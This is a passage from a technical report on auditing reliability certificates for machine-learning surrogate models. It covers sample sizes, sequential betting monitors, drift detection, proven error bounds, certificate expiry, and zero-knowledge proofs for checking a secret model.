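The auditor has to choose a row in advance. If they plan for 59 cases, find one large error, and then extend the audit to 93 cases because the second row allows one, a surrogate with a true large-error rate of exactly 5% gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

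### Getting more from each simulation

Certifying a 0.1% limit for the car surrogate would take 14 years of simulation, which is too long for an issuer. Laboratory experiments are also slow, so if a laboratory can determine five protein structures a month, auditing 59 new proteins takes about a year. Humidity forecasts are much easier to audit because the actual humidity is known within twelve hours, though the auditor still has to wait for enough independent weather samples.

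Stratified sampling gets more information from the same number of simulations. The auditor divides the passed predictions into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each group's result by its size. Suppose 90% of the passed predictions are for smooth shapes, with a false-pass rate of 1%, and 10% are for rough shapes, with a rate of 20%. The overall rate is then 2.9%. A random sample of 300 predictions would contain about 30 rough shapes, and its estimate would have a standard error of 0.97 percentage points.

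The best allocation samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors, which here means 207 smooth shapes and 93 rough ones. This reduces the standard error to 0.75 points. Random sampling would need about 500 cases to match it. The auditor doesn't know the two groups' error rates in advance, but can use the reliability score or a small pilot study to judge which group is likely worse.

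A zero-failure audit of the overall rate still needs 59 cases if the auditor stratifies the sample. If the issuer makes a separate 5% claim for each of five groups, the auditor needs 59 cases from each, or 295 in total.

A cheaper, less accurate reference can also help. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitors the quality of a language model's answers with two other language models as judges. The cheap judge rates every answer, and the strong judge, which costs eight times as much per call, rates a sample. The monitor corrects the cheap ratings by the average difference found in the sample. It detected an artificial drop in quality at 21–43% of the cost of having the strong judge rate every answer. An auditor of car surrogates could try the same with a coarse simulation for many shapes and a fine one for a few. The saving would depend on how closely the surrogate's errors measured against the coarse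 simulation track those measured against the fine one.

### Forty percent after ten looks

An audit describes the surrogate at one time, so the engineer will want to repeat it. If the certificate is true and the auditor runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on ten independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If an auditor runs an independent test every week at the 5% significance level, the chance of rejecting a true claim at least once reaches 93% within a year. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor who keeps checking until the interval excludes the claimed rate is likely to get that result eventually, even if the claim is true.

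Li tested a common industrial practice, which repeats a 5% significance test on a rolling window whenever a new observation arrives. This practice gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

An auditor can check the inputs instead of the errors without ground truth, but small samples can still cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors of input changes for 30 simulated days on census records whose distribution stayed the same. One of them, the population stability index, is widely used in credit scoring and compares the shares of cases that fall into ten bins. It gave an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300 or more. The shares vary a lot by chance in a small batch, and the usual alarm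 threshold isn't adjusted for this.

The Bonferroni correction is the standard remedy for false alarms caused by running many tests. Singh reports that it substantially reduced them, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without the correction, so the experiment doesn't support this. A detector can also give few false alarms because it is insensitive. One of the five detectors gave almost none but missed nearly every real change.

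### Betting against the certificate

Sequential tests avoid the problem because their false-alarm limit holds however often the auditor looks. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe one as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claimed rate ε on every passed prediction:

Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) · (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) · … · (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)).

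Here zᵢ is 1 if the i-th prediction has a large error and 0 if it doesn't. The stake λᵢ lies between 0 and 1/ε, and the auditor must choose it before seeing zᵢ. The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If δ is 5%, the alarm threshold is 20.

With a claimed rate of 5% and a constant stake of 2, each large error multiplies the auditor's wealth by 2.9, and each accurate prediction multiplies it by 0.9. If the true rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. Five large errors in the first 20 predictions would bring the wealth to about 42 and trigger an alarm.

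The false-alarm limit holds because the bets are fair or unfavorable to the auditor when the claim is true. (Mathematicians call wealth of this kind a supermartingale.) Suppose the auditor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If that happened with a probability above 5%, the average final wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, the starting wealth, which no strategy can achieve with such bets. The limit holds however many times the auditor checks the results.

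The size of the bet affects only how soon the auditor detects a real failure. With a stake of 2 and a true rate of 15%, the alarm comes after about 50 passed predictions on average. It takes longer if the surrogate worked well at first. After 100 predictions with only two large errors, the wealth is about 0.0003, and if the rate then jumps to 15%, the alarm comes about 165 predictions later. Timans and colleagues shorten this delay by adjusting the stake to past results and not betting while the observed error rate is below the claimed one.

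An auditor who never bets never raises an alarm, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence for the claim. To support the claim, the auditor reverses the bets and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(ε − z), which makes it grow with each accurate prediction. At the largest possible stake, 1/(1 − ε), an accurate prediction multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95 and a single large error reduces it to zero. The wealth then reaches 20 after 59 accurate predictions in a row, so the zero-failure audit is the case in which the auditor bets everything each time.

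With a more cautious stake of 0.8, the auditor needs 77 predictions if none has a large error, and 114 if one does. The auditor can check the wealth after every simulation, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and continue after an error without invalidating the result. This is probably the better plan when each simulation takes a lot of computation. But the conclusion applies to later predictions only if the population and the model stay the same.

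For one class of models, which specify ranges of probabilities instead of single values, *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) proves that any monitor with a valid false-alarm limit has a betting counterpart that keeps the same limit and never raises the alarm later.

### Monitors on images, turbines and mortgages

Timans and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of data with a claimed error rate of 10%. In the first test, they mixed a growing share of images of house numbers into a stream of ordinary photographs. In the second, they used a classifier trained on eleven years of satellite images to recognise land use in the following five years. The third test, which is closest to an engineering surrogate, used a model trained on data from a ship's gas turbine in good condition to predict the state of the compressor as it wore out.

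In all three, the simple running average of errors followed the true rate fairly well but gave false alarms. The betting method had the shortest delays of the methods that stayed within their false-alarm limit. It needs the correct answer after every prediction, which is realistic for a turbine with sensors but not for a new car body.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that bets on the ranks of new errors instead of on a claimed error rate. Its wealth grows when new errors keep ranking high among the calibration errors, which is unlikely under exchangeability. On three datasets with a harmful change, the test raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations. An earlier betting method that tracked the miss rate of the prediction intervals took 537 to 803.

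Tests based on ranks can also raise an alarm when the certificate is still true. In one experiment with data on medical spending, the change made the cases easier and coverage rose, but the standard rank test raised an alarm. WATCH avoided this by reweighting the calibration cases, much as weighted conformal prediction does. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested language models that look up documents before answering. When the scores changed but the misses did not, a standard rank test raised an alarm in 96.9% of runs, and a monitor that counts misses did so in 0.3%. An auditor of a claimed rate should therefore count misses and keep a rank test as an early warning.

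Monitors also depend on assumptions. Early versions of the WATCH paper stated a central theorem without a condition it needs. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition, which holds in the setting of their experiments.

An alarm is useful only if the issuer also knows what to repair. When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers refinance, and a model may predict too few early repayments even though it still ranks the loans correctly. Xu separates errors in the level of repayments from errors in the ranking by taking the number of repayments each month as given and testing only which loans were repaid. The probability that a particular set of loans was repaid then depends on the slope, which measures how strongly the model's scores relate to repayment, and not on the overall level of repayments.

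Xu applied this to 20,000 loans a month from January 2016 to August 2025, with one model retrained every January and another left unchanged. The test of the level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. The main test of the slope, which has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, raised no alarm for either model. A more sensitive rule for changes in the slope signalled a weaker relationship for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a stronger one for the retrained model in August 2019. This rule guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, which is weak over almost ten years. In simulations, however, false alarms were much rarer than that.

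Xu recommends recalibrating after a level alarm and reviewing the model after evidence that the slope has fallen too far. A similar approach would make sense for reliability scores. A new cut-off may be enough if errors have grown but the score still ranks them well, but it can't repair a score that no longer ranks them.

A failure confined to one group can be lost in the average. In Li's experiments, a single test of all answers never detected a mild drop in quality on one topic, even when the strong judge rated 30% of the answers. Separate tests by topic could detect it with the same amount of rating, but they need a higher threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With 20 groups, the required wealth rises from 20 to 400, and reaching it takes roughly twice as many cases.

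The reference can also change. A language-model judge may get a silent update, and a simulation program may get a new version with a different turbulence model. Li's remedy is to have the judge regularly re-rate a fixed set of answers that also have human ratings. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these old answers, so a shift in the judge's ratings of them indicates that the judge has changed. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs with a new judge version, and in 110 of 120 runs in which stricter instructions to the judge had also disturbed the main monitor. The car auditor could similarly rerun a few stored shapes after every update of the simulation software.

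### Rerunning a proof

An auditor can test a proven error bound without new ground truth, as long as the question is whether the stated equations have been solved accurately. The auditor reruns the checker on the stored fields, which takes about a second for Dovelos's heart-tissue problem. Most of the work is examining the specification and the checker.

Someone who knows the application should check the specification by comparing its geometry, material values and boundary conditions with the device the engineer wants to build. Mistakes at this stage are common enough to worry about. Dovelos cites a benchmark in which 39–40% of the simulation input files that language models generated described the wrong equations. If a language model also writes the specification, the same mistake could appear in both the specification and the input file, and the checker would accept it.

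The auditor can test the checker by giving it problems with known solutions and certificates with planted errors. Someone else can write a second checker from the mathematical description, which would expose mistakes in code that the solver and the first checker share. Dovelos provides some reassurance that the checker isn't tailored to one solver. When FEniCSx, a widely used simulation package, computed both fields for the same problem, the proven limits on the impedance were identical to those for Dovelos's own solver.

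An auditor who relies on a mesh study has to choose a safety factor, and the proof does not require one. For one family of FEniCSx grids, the usual factor of 1.25 gave a range from 93.5687 to 93.9499 Ω, which ends just below the true impedance of 93.9503 Ω. A more cautious factor of 3 gave a range that includes it. The proven interval contained the true value on every grid.

### Reading the file

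No checker can verify a documented judgement, so the auditor has to examine the evidence and question the people who made it. Recomputing the reported figures from the original data is the easiest part, and it can reveal errors in the analysis as well as copying errors. In a credit example from Sokolov and colleagues, ignoring the correlation between two models' errors made the combined interval 24% too narrow. An auditor could detect this mistake from the results for each borrower, but not from the two models' published intervals.

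The auditor should also look for a test that could have blocked approval, and for proof that the issuer set its limit before seeing the result. The risk rating is harder to check, but a second qualified person could rate the risk without seeing the first rating. If one rates the FDA's vial inspector as medium risk and the other as high, the file depends on a disputed judgement, and its readers should know that.

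Finally, the auditor can use the zero-failure calculation again to compare the stated use with the real one. If the auditor draws 59 uses at random from the customer's records and all of them fall within the stated purpose, then with 95% confidence fewer than 5% of all recorded uses fall outside it. The auditor only has to read the records, so checking even 299 cases may be practical.

| Kind of certificate | What the auditor checks | What it costs | What stays unseen |
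|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability score | Whether the number follows from the stated procedure, and how well it ranks new cases | Little to recompute; one ground truth per case to test the ranking | How often passed predictions are wrong, unless the issuer adds a claimed rate |
| Statistical guarantee | Large errors among new passed predictions | 59 ground truths for a 5% limit, 299 for 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% | Which predictions are wrong, failures in small groups, later changes |
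| Proven bound | The certificate, the specification and the checker | About a second per prediction in Dovelos's case, plus expert time for the specification and the checker | Whether the equations and material values match the real object |
| Documented judgement | The evidence, the limits set in advance and the actual use | Expert time, plus the cost of repeating the main test | Risks that none of the assessors thought of |

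### When a certificate should lapse

A statistical certificate should lapse as soon as the issuer changes the model, even if the new version is better on average. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* includes a simulation in which a smaller language model replaced a larger one, with a target miss rate of 10%. The miss rate rose to 15.4% with thresholds set from the old model's scores, but was 8.9% when they were set from new calibration data. Routine retraining can also make a certificate out of date. In Xu's data from before the held-back period, the rule for slope changes raised an alarm for the retrained model in January 2005, the month of its first retraining after monitoring began. The relationship had become stronger, but a certificate for the old version would no longer have described the model in use.

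The certificate should also lapse if the reference simulation changes, if the customer's cases no longer come from the agreed population, or if a sequential test raises an alarm. An expiry date covers changes that nobody has noticed. If the auditor can run only one car simulation a week, the betting test above needs about a year to detect that the false-pass rate has risen from 5% to 15%, and the engineer would be using the surrogate throughout that year.

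A certificate's expiry date should depend on how quickly ground truth arrives. Sokolov and colleagues' example certificate has to be renewed after 90 days, which would suit a humidity model with new measurements every day. For the car surrogate, even the smallest audit for a 5% limit takes 14 weeks on 1,536 cores, so a 90-day certificate would expire before the auditor had finished the tests needed to renew it.

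A proven bound on a particular prediction doesn't expire with time, because it concerns one output and one specification. It lapses if someone finds a mistake in the checker, and then every certificate the checker accepted needs checking again. A documented judgement should lapse when the use changes, even if the model hasn't. If the engineer starts ordering production tools based on a surrogate approved for early screening, she needs a new judgement.

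## Checking a certificate when the model is secret

A certificate that lapses when the issuer changes the model is useful only if someone can detect the change. This is difficult when the company selling a surrogate keeps the surrogate's weights secret. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes the conflict between laws that may require a high degree of auditability and developers who want to protect proprietary models and confidential data.

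An auditor who can only send inputs to the issuer's server can't tell whether the model that answers is the one customers use. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a provider may secretly serve a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises. An issuer could also change the confidence a model reports for some cases without changing its accuracy.

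*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes auditing, in which the provider trusts the verifier with access to the training data, from certification, in which neither side trusts the other. Cryptographic proofs are meant for certification.

### Computing with hidden numbers

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. In the simplest kind, the issuer combines the weights with a long random number and publishes a short fingerprint of the result. In practice, nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint or find other weights that match it. But to prove later that a model is the one it committed to, the issuer would have to hand over the weights.

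A zero-knowledge proof lets the issuer show that hidden data satisfy a stated condition without revealing anything else about them. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) introduces the idea with a program that decides who is eligible for a benefit. An applicant could prove that her income is below the limit without saying what it is. For a surrogate model, the hidden data are the weights, and the condition is that these weights produce a given drag coefficient for a given car shape.

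Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, use a method that attaches a tag to every hidden number. The issuer holds the number x and its tag M. The auditor holds two secret keys, K and Δ, such that

M = K + Δ·x.

Both sides work with remainders after division by a fixed prime. Suppose the prime is 101, Δ is 7, K is 20 and x is 5, so M is 55. If the issuer later claims that x was 6, it needs the tag 62, which it can't work out without knowing Δ. A guess would succeed about once in 100 tries here, and practically never with the large numbers used in real systems. The auditor doesn't have M, so it learns nothing about x.

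The sum of two tags is also a valid tag for the sum of the two hidden numbers, with the sum of their K keys, so the parties can add numbers that only one of them knows. Multiplication takes some extra messages. With both operations, the parties can work through a whole network's computation on the hidden numbers, from the weights to the output.

### A calibration test behind a curtain

Rabanser and colleagues use this to test the calibration of classifiers that state a confidence with each answer. The test has six steps:

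1. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers, and publishes the number of confidence bins and the largest acceptable gap, α.
2. The issuer commits to the model and to the reference cases.
3. For each case, the issuer proves that the committed model produces a certain hidden set of class probabilities. The largest of these is the confidence, and its class is the answer.
4. The issuer proves that each confidence went into the right bin. Each bin has three hidden totals: the number of cases, the sum of their confidences, and the number of correct answers.
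5. For each bin, the issuer proves that |correct answers − sum of confidences| ≤ α × number of cases.
6. The parties reveal one result, which is whether every bin passed.

Suppose 100 cases fall into the bin from 0.3 to 0.4, their confidences add up to 35, and 90 of the answers are correct. With α at 0.1, the difference of 55 exceeds the limit of 10, so the model fails. The auditor doesn't find out which bin caused the failure.

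Rabanser and colleagues tried this on five classification tasks, each with an unaltered model and a version whose confidence they had altered for one group of cases. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every task, so an accuracy test would not have detected the alteration.

| Task | Reference cases | Calibration error, honest | Calibration error, altered | Gap in the affected bin | Total proving time |
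|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 420 | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 14 seconds |
| Loan repayment (Credit) | 9,000 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 1 hour |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 9,769 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 2 hours |
| Age from a photograph (UTKFace) | 4,741 | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 18 days |
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-100) | 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | Up to 39 days |

The last column is the published time per case multiplied by the number of cases. The times are for a laptop that simulated both parties, and the times for photographs are estimates. For the age model, the two parties would also have to exchange about 6 terabytes of data.

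The altered models stand out next to the honest ones, but an auditor sees only one model and has to choose α without that comparison. Rabanser and colleagues suggest 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic range for the overall calibration error. With a limit of 0.03, both versions of the two tabular models would pass and both versions of the other three would fail, so the limit wouldn't distinguish honest from altered models on any task.

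Testing each bin is more sensitive, because the gap in the affected bin is much larger than the average gap. But the honest age model has an average gap of 0.067, so at least one of its bins must have a gap that large or larger. The auditor therefore needs to know how well calibrated an honest model of that kind usually is, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend a baseline study to find out. Small bins also cause false alarms. A perfectly calibrated model with 50 answers at 80% confidence would exceed a limit of 0.03 about 60% of the time by chance. Rabanser and colleagues rightly treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of dishonesty.

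### What the proof takes for granted

The result depends heavily on the reference cases. If the auditor supplies them, the issuer can't pick easy ones, but collecting cases the issuer hasn't seen may take a lot of work. The issuer can instead supply hidden cases, but then it has to be trusted to choose representative ones. When Rabanser and colleagues removed cases of the affected group from the reference data, detection became less reliable on every task. Similarly, a set of reference cars without any SUVs would provide no evidence about SUVs.

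The proof also assumes the reference answers are correct. If the auditor's drag coefficients come from a simulation with the wrong turbulence model, the conclusion can be wrong even if every step of the proof is valid.

A surrogate that predicts a pressure field has no class probabilities to sort into bins. Rabanser and colleagues show that the stated uncertainty of a model that predicts a number can also be altered, but they don't provide a proof for that case.

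A car surrogate may not need such an elaborate proof, though. Customers already see its predictions, so the issuer could reveal the predictions and reliability scores for the auditor's shapes and prove only that these outputs came from the committed models. The auditor could then count large errors or compute a conformal interval directly from them. Hiding the outputs matters mainly if the issuer fears someone could use them to copy the model.

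The simulations in such an audit would probably take longer than the proofs. An audit of a 5% limit uses about 95 shapes, and simulating them takes 14 weeks. At 333 seconds each, the estimate for the age model, the proofs would take about nine hours. Proofs for a car surrogate could be slower, because the surrogate may be much larger than the age model and a likelihood score requires several runs of a second network. But even if they took a hundred times as long, they would finish in just over five weeks.

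Another drawback of the tags is that the auditor, who holds the keys, could produce a valid tag for any number. A record of the exchange is therefore no evidence to a customer who distrusts the auditor. Other kinds of proof can be passed on. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, package such proofs into attestations that a model with fixed, private weights reaches a stated performance on public inputs. These attestations come closer to being certificates because someone else can check them.

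### From the audited model to the model in use

An audit of a committed model helps the engineer only if the prediction on her screen comes from that model. The issuer can prove this for each prediction, but the proof takes far longer than the prediction. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a test of zkGPT, a system for proving the outputs of language models, in which a proof for 64 tokens (pieces of text) took 147.7 seconds, while generating the response took 0.095 seconds.

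She can check a random sample of predictions instead of requiring a proof for every one, as *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) suggests. If she picks 59 predictions at random after the issuer has delivered them, and the issuer proves that all 59 came from the committed model, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the delivered predictions came from anything else.

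Xia and colleagues explain why these proofs are slow to produce. AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the network, and these values can take up far more memory than the model itself.

Checking is much faster than repeating the calculation because the auditor uses random challenges. In the sumcheck protocol, which many of these systems use for matrix multiplication, checking a claim about a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 short rounds. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the issuer answers with a simple polynomial that has to fit the previous answer. The auditor would almost certainly catch an issuer who started from a false sum.

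*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by proving how well a finished model performs instead of how its developer trained it. The auditor first fixes a measure of loss and an acceptable range, and the developer commits to the model. The auditor chooses the test data only after this commitment, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves that the committed model's loss on those data lies within the range.

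The reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a test of 512 tokens, after a one-off commitment that takes two to three and a half minutes. Verification takes less than half a second. These totals are estimates for a complete audit, because they add up operations measured separately on synthetic inputs.

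The method can use different measures of loss, so it would also apply to the average squared error of a surrogate's drag predictions, though someone would have to build the proof for the surrogate's architecture. A proof of how many passed predictions have errors above the tolerance would be more useful to the engineer.

Rounding matters more for physics than for text. Liang and colleagues round the model's weights to integers and prove the value of the loss for this rounded copy. The changes in loss they want to detect are much larger than the error from rounding. A physical field can be more sensitive to rounding, as Dovelos's very thin cells near the electrode showed. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) describes a proof system that works directly in double-precision arithmetic, the usual standard for scientific computing. An issuer who uses a rounded copy for the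 audit should at least serve the same copy to customers.

Commercial use is still some way off. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered such proofs, and rated the technique "Requires R&D", mainly because of the overhead for the largest models. The outlook is better for surrogates, many of which are tiny in comparison, such as the wave surrogate of Raonić and colleagues.

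### Letting one outsider in

The issuer can instead give the model to a third party that both sides trust, under a confidentiality agreement. The third party runs the tests at ordinary speed and publishes the results with a fingerprint of the weights.

This person can also learn more than a zero-knowledge proof would show, because the proof covers only the questions the parties agreed on beforehand. Someone with the weights and training data can investigate anything suspicious, such as test cases that also appear in the training set, or the large weight on a silent sensor channel in the example of Shakhovska and colleagues. For a first audit of a surrogate, giving a person this access is probably the better choice if both parties can agree on someone.

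But everyone else has to trust the third party, and the fingerprint doesn't show which model the issuer's server runs afterwards. Xia and colleagues list some ways to check which model ran without a full proof. Special hardware can certify which program it ran, and it is fast, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several providers can run the same model and compare results, which works if one of them is honest, but each of them needs a copy of the secret model. Fingerprints of a network's internal activity take little computation but provide only statistical evidence.

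### When the model doesn't matter

For some claims, the auditor needs neither the model nor a commitment to it. Dovelos's checker doesn't use the model, so its error bound holds even if the issuer has secretly replaced the model.

A customer can also audit a random sample of the passed predictions she has already received. The result describes those predictions even if the issuer used three different models to make them. It applies to future predictions only if the issuer keeps using the same models in the same way.

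This may be enough for humidity forecasts, because new measurements arrive every day and would soon reveal a worse model. A commitment is more useful for car surrogates, because each audit takes so long. If the issuer can prove that every customer gets the audited model, customers with similar designs can all rely on the same set of simulations.
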